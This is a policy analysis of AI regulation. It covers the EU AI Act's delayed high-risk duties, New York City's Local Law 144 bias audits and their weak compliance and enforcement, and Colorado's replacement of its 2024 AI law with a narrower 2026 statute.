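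Critics of the delay can point to the pressure for weaker rules. Cooley reports that industry and member states had raised serious concerns about the pace of implementation. *Innovation or irrelevance*, by SOMO, a Dutch group that investigates multinational companies, found that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than €35 million in 2025 on influencing EU technology rules. That sum covers much more than the AI Act, and it does not show that lobbying caused the delay.

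The postponement benefited companies. Recruitment software, for example, has sixteen more months before it must comply. A high-risk system already on the market before the start date generally has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, so software launched during those months and left largely unchanged may never have to meet the duties.

Companies that wanted the AI Act to require less of them mostly got later deadlines instead. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and complains that the EU "only bought (itself) more time". If the EU had mainly wanted to relieve companies of those demands, it would probably have cut them further.

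The missing standards best explain why the EU decided on a delay, but they explain less well why the amendments postponed all the main high-risk duties together. One of those duties was logging, which software has done for decades and for which an international draft standard was already out for enquiry in early 2026. Legislators worried only about engineering could have kept the logging duty on schedule and postponed those on bias and data quality. The EU's legislators may have wanted one date for simplicity, or to satisfy companies and governments that wanted more time. There is no good evidence that companies deliberately slowed the standards committees.

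Under the Stanford group's definition, a duty is technically feasible only if engineers have agreed on a solution. A published standard is good evidence that they have, but a missing one does not prove the duty infeasible, because the committee may just have been slow, understaffed or divided over policy. The EU could have asked JTC 21 to state, for each duty, whether the committee lacked a working method, agreement on the goal or just time. Legislators would then have known which duties needed a delay and which needed a clearer text.

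### A year before the new deadline

The quality management standard, EN 18286, is the first of the main standards to be finished. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a July data sheet from Luxembourg, lists it as published. The drafts on data sets, bias, risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity were still in development. JTC 21 had 35 documents in progress, though not all concern the AI Act.

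Even EN 18286 may not yet give companies legal protection. Digital Policy Alert calls it a harmonised standard in force since October 14, 2026, but iTeh's June entry listed it as "Not Harmonized", and it has no known citation in the Official Journal. The European Commission reviews standards after they are published, according to its *General FAQ*.

The working group on data had planned to send its draft to the Commission by June 15, 2026, before a public enquiry. EN 18286 took about nine months from the start of its enquiry to publication. If the data standard enters its enquiry in January 2027 and takes as long, it will appear around October. That would leave two months before the first duties begin for the Commission to review and cite the standard and for companies to check their data.

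The Commission can fill a gap in the standards either by issuing guidance, which it has said it might do, or by writing its own "common specifications", which would also give companies a presumption of conformity. It told the ombudsman that it was not planning such specifications but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. Under either route, officials would decide the technical questions that the AI Act had left to the committees.

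## Rules tested in practice: New York City and Colorado

New York City required employers to measure bias in hiring software before there was a technical standard for doing so. The city council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and it has applied since July 5, 2023. An employer may not use certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. Three years of experience with the law show how employers behave under such a duty. Colorado passed a much broader law in 2024 but repealed it before it took effect.

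### The impact ratio

The audit has to report an "impact ratio" for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. The auditor divides the share of a group that the tool selects by the share of the most successful group. If the tool selects 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, the women's ratio is

0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6.

New York City's Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.6, which is below the US employment regulator's 80% guideline, and keep using the tool.

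The calculation is simple, but auditors need to know applicants' race and sex, which many applicants don't state. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) examined all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. They showed that, because of the missing answers, the true ratio could often be below 0.8 even when the reported ratio was not. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9. It also selects 10 of 50 applicants who didn't state their sex. If all 50 are women, the true ratio is 0.73.

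Auditors also need enough applicants. Suppose a fair tool gives everyone a 50% chance of being selected. With ten women and ten men, one sex's selection rate will be less than 0.8 times the other's about 56% of the time, purely by luck. With 1,000 of each, this will almost never happen.

Even an accurate ratio omits important information. The audits do not cover age, disability or pregnancy. They also do not measure whether a tool picks good workers, so a tool that chose people at random would score very well. For tools that give scores, auditors count how many people in each group score above the median, which may have little to do with how employers use the scores. If 500 of 1,000 women and 500 of 1,000 men score above the median, the ratio is a perfect 1, even if the employer interviews only the top 20 people and all of them are men.

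New York City's rules specify what auditors must report but leave much of the method open. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that auditors still have to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

### A narrower definition

The statute defined hiring tools broadly, covering any computational process based on machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI that classifies or recommends candidates, according to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024). But a tool also had to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had to decide what that meant.

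The department held two rounds of public comment and twice postponed the law. Its final rules of April 2023 cover a tool only if the employer does one of three things with the tool's output:

- relies on it alone;
- gives it more weight than any other criterion;
- uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways, including by people.

An employer that gives the software's score 34% of the weight, and an interview and a work sample 33% each, therefore needs an audit, but an employer that weights all three equally doesn't, as long as the score never overrules the other two. Two companies using identical software can have different duties, and outsiders can't see how either one weighs the score.

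Gerchick and colleagues report that Groves and colleagues studied the comments and found that industry lobbying had shaped the definition. Technical feasibility does not explain this kind of limit, because the impact ratio is equally easy to calculate whether a score counts for 33% or 34%.

### The search for audits at 391 employers

*Null Compliance* (2024), a study by researchers at Cornell University, Consumer Reports and the research institute Data & Society, had 155 students act as job seekers and search 391 employers' websites for the required documents. About five months after the law took effect, the students found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%).

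The researchers did not accuse the other employers of breaking the law. A company without a visible audit might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. It might still be looking for an auditor, have kept a completed audit private to avoid a lawsuit, or have posted the report where job seekers would not find it. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders cannot tell whether the company is breaking the law. Jacob Metcalf, one of the researchers, said employers had "almost unlimited discretion" over whether the rule applied to them, according to NYSSCPA, the state's society of accountants.

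In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective" (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). The department had trouble spotting violations when employers disclosed nothing (comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx, 2025). City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 at the same companies (Langley, *NYC Local Law 144*, 2026). The department promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations (Timko and Schmidt, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*).

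### Why so few employers published audits

The numbers may be low because the audits were hard to do, because the definition let employers opt out, or because employers had little reason to fear enforcement.

The audits were difficult partly because most employers lease their hiring software, and neither they nor their auditors usually have direct access to the vendor's system and training data. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) built a tool to automate the audits, and their paper *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* also reports problems with data requirements and reliability. But the 116 published audits show that the required calculation was feasible for at least some employers, and there is no known evidence that many employers tried to get an audit and failed. A thorough test of whether a tool discriminates would be much harder, but the law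 doesn't require one.

The definition is a better explanation, because it let employers easily and lawfully avoid the audit while keeping their software. They could give the score slightly less weight or merely describe their hiring process differently.

Weak enforcement made it less risky to ignore the law. The department relied on complaints, but applicants couldn't easily complain about a tool they didn't know existed. Fines are $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation could in theory cost up to $547,500 a year. According to *Null Compliance*, a discrimination case could cost far more, so an employer that expected a bad ratio might reasonably prefer the fine to publishing evidence against itself. The comptroller's 17 findings also show that the definition doesn't explain everything, since a careful check was enough to reveal some of the problems.

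Some employers may have complied by giving up the tools. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that the law had made employers wary of using them. A company that stopped using its tool would look the same as one that was ignoring the law.

The definition and weak enforcement probably explain more of the missing audits than technical difficulty does, but nobody knows how much each contributed. The city could have found out by requiring every large employer to file a short form stating whether it used hiring software, whether it considered the software covered, and if not, why. A line on the form for employers that had tried and failed to get an audit would have given the council direct evidence on feasibility.

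### Colorado's 2024 law

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205 required much more than an annual calculation. It covered AI systems used for important decisions about jobs, housing, loans, insurance, education, health care and other services. Companies that developed or used these systems had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Companies that used them generally also had to run a risk-management programme and assess each system's impact, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026).

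Governor Jared Polis signed the bill "with reservations" in May 2024. In a letter to legislators, he warned of a complex compliance regime and of a patchwork of state laws that could hamper innovation and competition, according to Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026). He wanted the legislature to refine the law before it took effect.

Attempts to do so in 2025 failed, and the legislature delayed the law's start from February to June 30, 2026. Polis then convened a task force, which met for six months and proposed a new framework. Colorado House Democrats' *House Passes Bill to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* credits the task force with many of the provisions that replaced the 2024 law.

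Meanwhile, the AI developer xAI had sued to block the law. According to the National Law Review, the US Justice Department moved to join the case on April 24, 2026, the first time it had joined a challenge to a state AI law, and the court suspended enforcement three days later. Legislators introduced the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on May 1. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the bill passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on May 14.

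### The law that starts in January 2027

The signed text, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), drops the duties that would have been hardest to measure.

| Subject | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Reasonable care to prevent it | No separate duty; existing discrimination law applies |
| Internal checks | Risk programme and impact assessments | Keep records for three years |
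| Developers | Reasonable care and documentation | Tell users about intended uses, training data, known limits and updates |
| After an adverse decision | Notice, correction of data and an appeal | Explanation within 30 days, correction of data and human review |
| Limit on human review | "If technically feasible" | "To the extent commercially reasonable" |
| Start | June 30, 2026, after a delay; never took effect | January 1, 2027 |

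The new limit on human review better reflects the obstacle companies could face, which is the cost of reviewing thousands of applications. Technical feasibility was seldom going to be an obstacle, because a company can nearly always have a person look at a refused application again. Colorado kept the technical test in a separate law on chatbots, which starts on the same day and deals with an engineering problem. Operators must use "technically feasible measures" to stop chatbots from producing certain prohibited content, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026).

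The 2026 law covers a system only if it "materially influences" a decision, which raises the same problem as New York's definition. The attorney general's draft rules of October 2026 address this by putting the burden of proof on the company. If a decision-maker looked at the system's output about a person and the decision agreed with it, the rules presume the output influenced the decision. The company can rebut this, for example by showing that someone reviewed substantial information independently.

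Crenshaw (2026) objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, a letter for the US Chamber of Commerce, that a careful reviewer will often agree with an accurate tool. That is true, but New York's experience shows the risk of letting employers decide for themselves how much a tool influenced them.

Enforcement may be weak in Colorado too. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first budget year, assuming the law would require 0.4 of a full-time post. The law has no exemption for small businesses (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*), so this part-time post has to cover a very large number of companies. The law may therefore be technically feasible but beyond the department's capacity to enforce.

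### Which of Colorado's objections were technical

The most serious technical question about the 2024 law was whether a company could test a system it had bought from someone else. A firm with 20 applicants a year can't calculate a meaningful impact ratio, and it usually can't inspect the vendor's model. But the vendor could combine results from hundreds of customers, so the test may be feasible for the vendor even when no single customer can do it. The 2024 law partly addressed small companies' difficulty by exempting many with fewer than 50 employees from the impact assessments. The 2026 law doesn't require anyone to test for discrimination, so the question doesn't arise.

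Most of the documented objections were not about technical feasibility. Polis wrote about complexity and competition. Technology companies worried about costs and burdens, and many in the industry said the law would drive companies away from Colorado, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. Some feared private lawsuits, although only the attorney general could enforce the law. Senator James Coleman, one of the new bill's sponsors, said it was "reasonable for businesses to comply with", according to the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*. His statement is closer to a claim about burden than about engineering.

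Feasibility may have contributed to the repeal, but there is no good evidence that it was the deciding factor. The lawsuit, federal pressure and worries about the state's economy are at least equally plausible explanations.

The Chamber's letter contains different kinds of objections. The Chamber calls one draft rule "operationally infeasible" because companies would have to name every source of a person's data, including sources used by their vendors' suppliers. This is a genuine feasibility objection, since a company can't name a supplier that its vendor keeps secret. The statute itself requires companies to name sources only to the extent that the developer has given them the necessary information. The Chamber proposes that companies instead identify whoever gave them the data directly, which suggests that a narrower duty would be feasible.

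The letter's other requests mostly concern time, cost and trade secrets. The Chamber asked for at least 12 more months or staged start dates, an estimate of the compliance costs, and permission to withhold a person's score. A company could easily disclose the score, but the Chamber was concerned that competitors or fraudsters might work out from it how the model calculates scores. Consumer groups including EPIC asked for stronger rules.

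### What practice can and can't reveal

Someone forecasting how Local Law 144 would work could have established that auditors know how to calculate an impact ratio, but would have had much more trouble predicting how many employers would decide that the law didn't apply to them. Only experience with a law reliably shows how companies interpret its definitions, whether applicants complain, and which duties companies quietly ignore.

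This evidence takes a long time to arrive. The comptroller's review came out four years after the council passed Local Law 144. By then Colorado had written its 2024 law, and other states had started to write their own. Colorado's original duties produced no such evidence, so neither supporters nor opponents can show whether companies would have coped with them.

A rule that nobody enforces is also a poor test of feasibility. If 95% of employers publish no audit and face no penalty, they might have been unable to comply or might not have tried. High compliance can mislead too, because employers could have published an audit for every covered tool in New York without anyone learning whether the tools discriminate.

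### Ways to learn sooner

A review clause, which requires officials to evaluate a law by a certain date, works only if someone has been collecting the right information. New York's department kept no central collection of audits, so Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for them. Employers and auditors sometimes replaced an old report with a new one at the same web address, and one report disappeared before the researchers saved it. A public register would have preserved the reports and cost little.

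Colorado's new law does require regular reports. From January 2028, the attorney general must tell legislators how many cases the office has brought, how many companies it has given 60 days to correct a violation, and how many of them failed to do so. Those failures could be a sign that companies can't meet some duties, but the report doesn't have to say why they failed. It also doesn't have to estimate how many companies use covered systems, so legislators won't be able to calculate a compliance rate. The reporting requirement is in the same subsection as the 60-day correction period, which expires on January 1, 2030, so there will be only two reports unless the legislature extends it.

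A pilot can produce evidence before a requirement applies widely. New York could have started with its own agencies, which Local Law 144 also covers, and recorded how many applicants stated their race and sex, what the audits cost, and how often vendors handed over data. This would have revealed the technical problems within a year or so, but it would have been much worse at revealing evasion, because an agency that has agreed to an audit has no reason to argue that its software falls outside the law's definition.

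A phased start applies a rule to some companies first, or begins with some of its duties, so legislators can learn from experience before the whole rule takes effect. A general postponement like the EU's only gives companies more time. Large employers could go first because they can best afford the work, but they also have the most applicants, so their success in calculating impact ratios would be weak evidence that a firm hiring five people a year could do the same. A legislature that mainly wants to learn could instead choose half of the vendors of hiring software at random and apply the duty to them a year early. If those vendors' customers started giving the software's score less weight and the other vendors' customers did not, legislators would know that they needed to revise the definition of covered software before extending the duty to everyone else.
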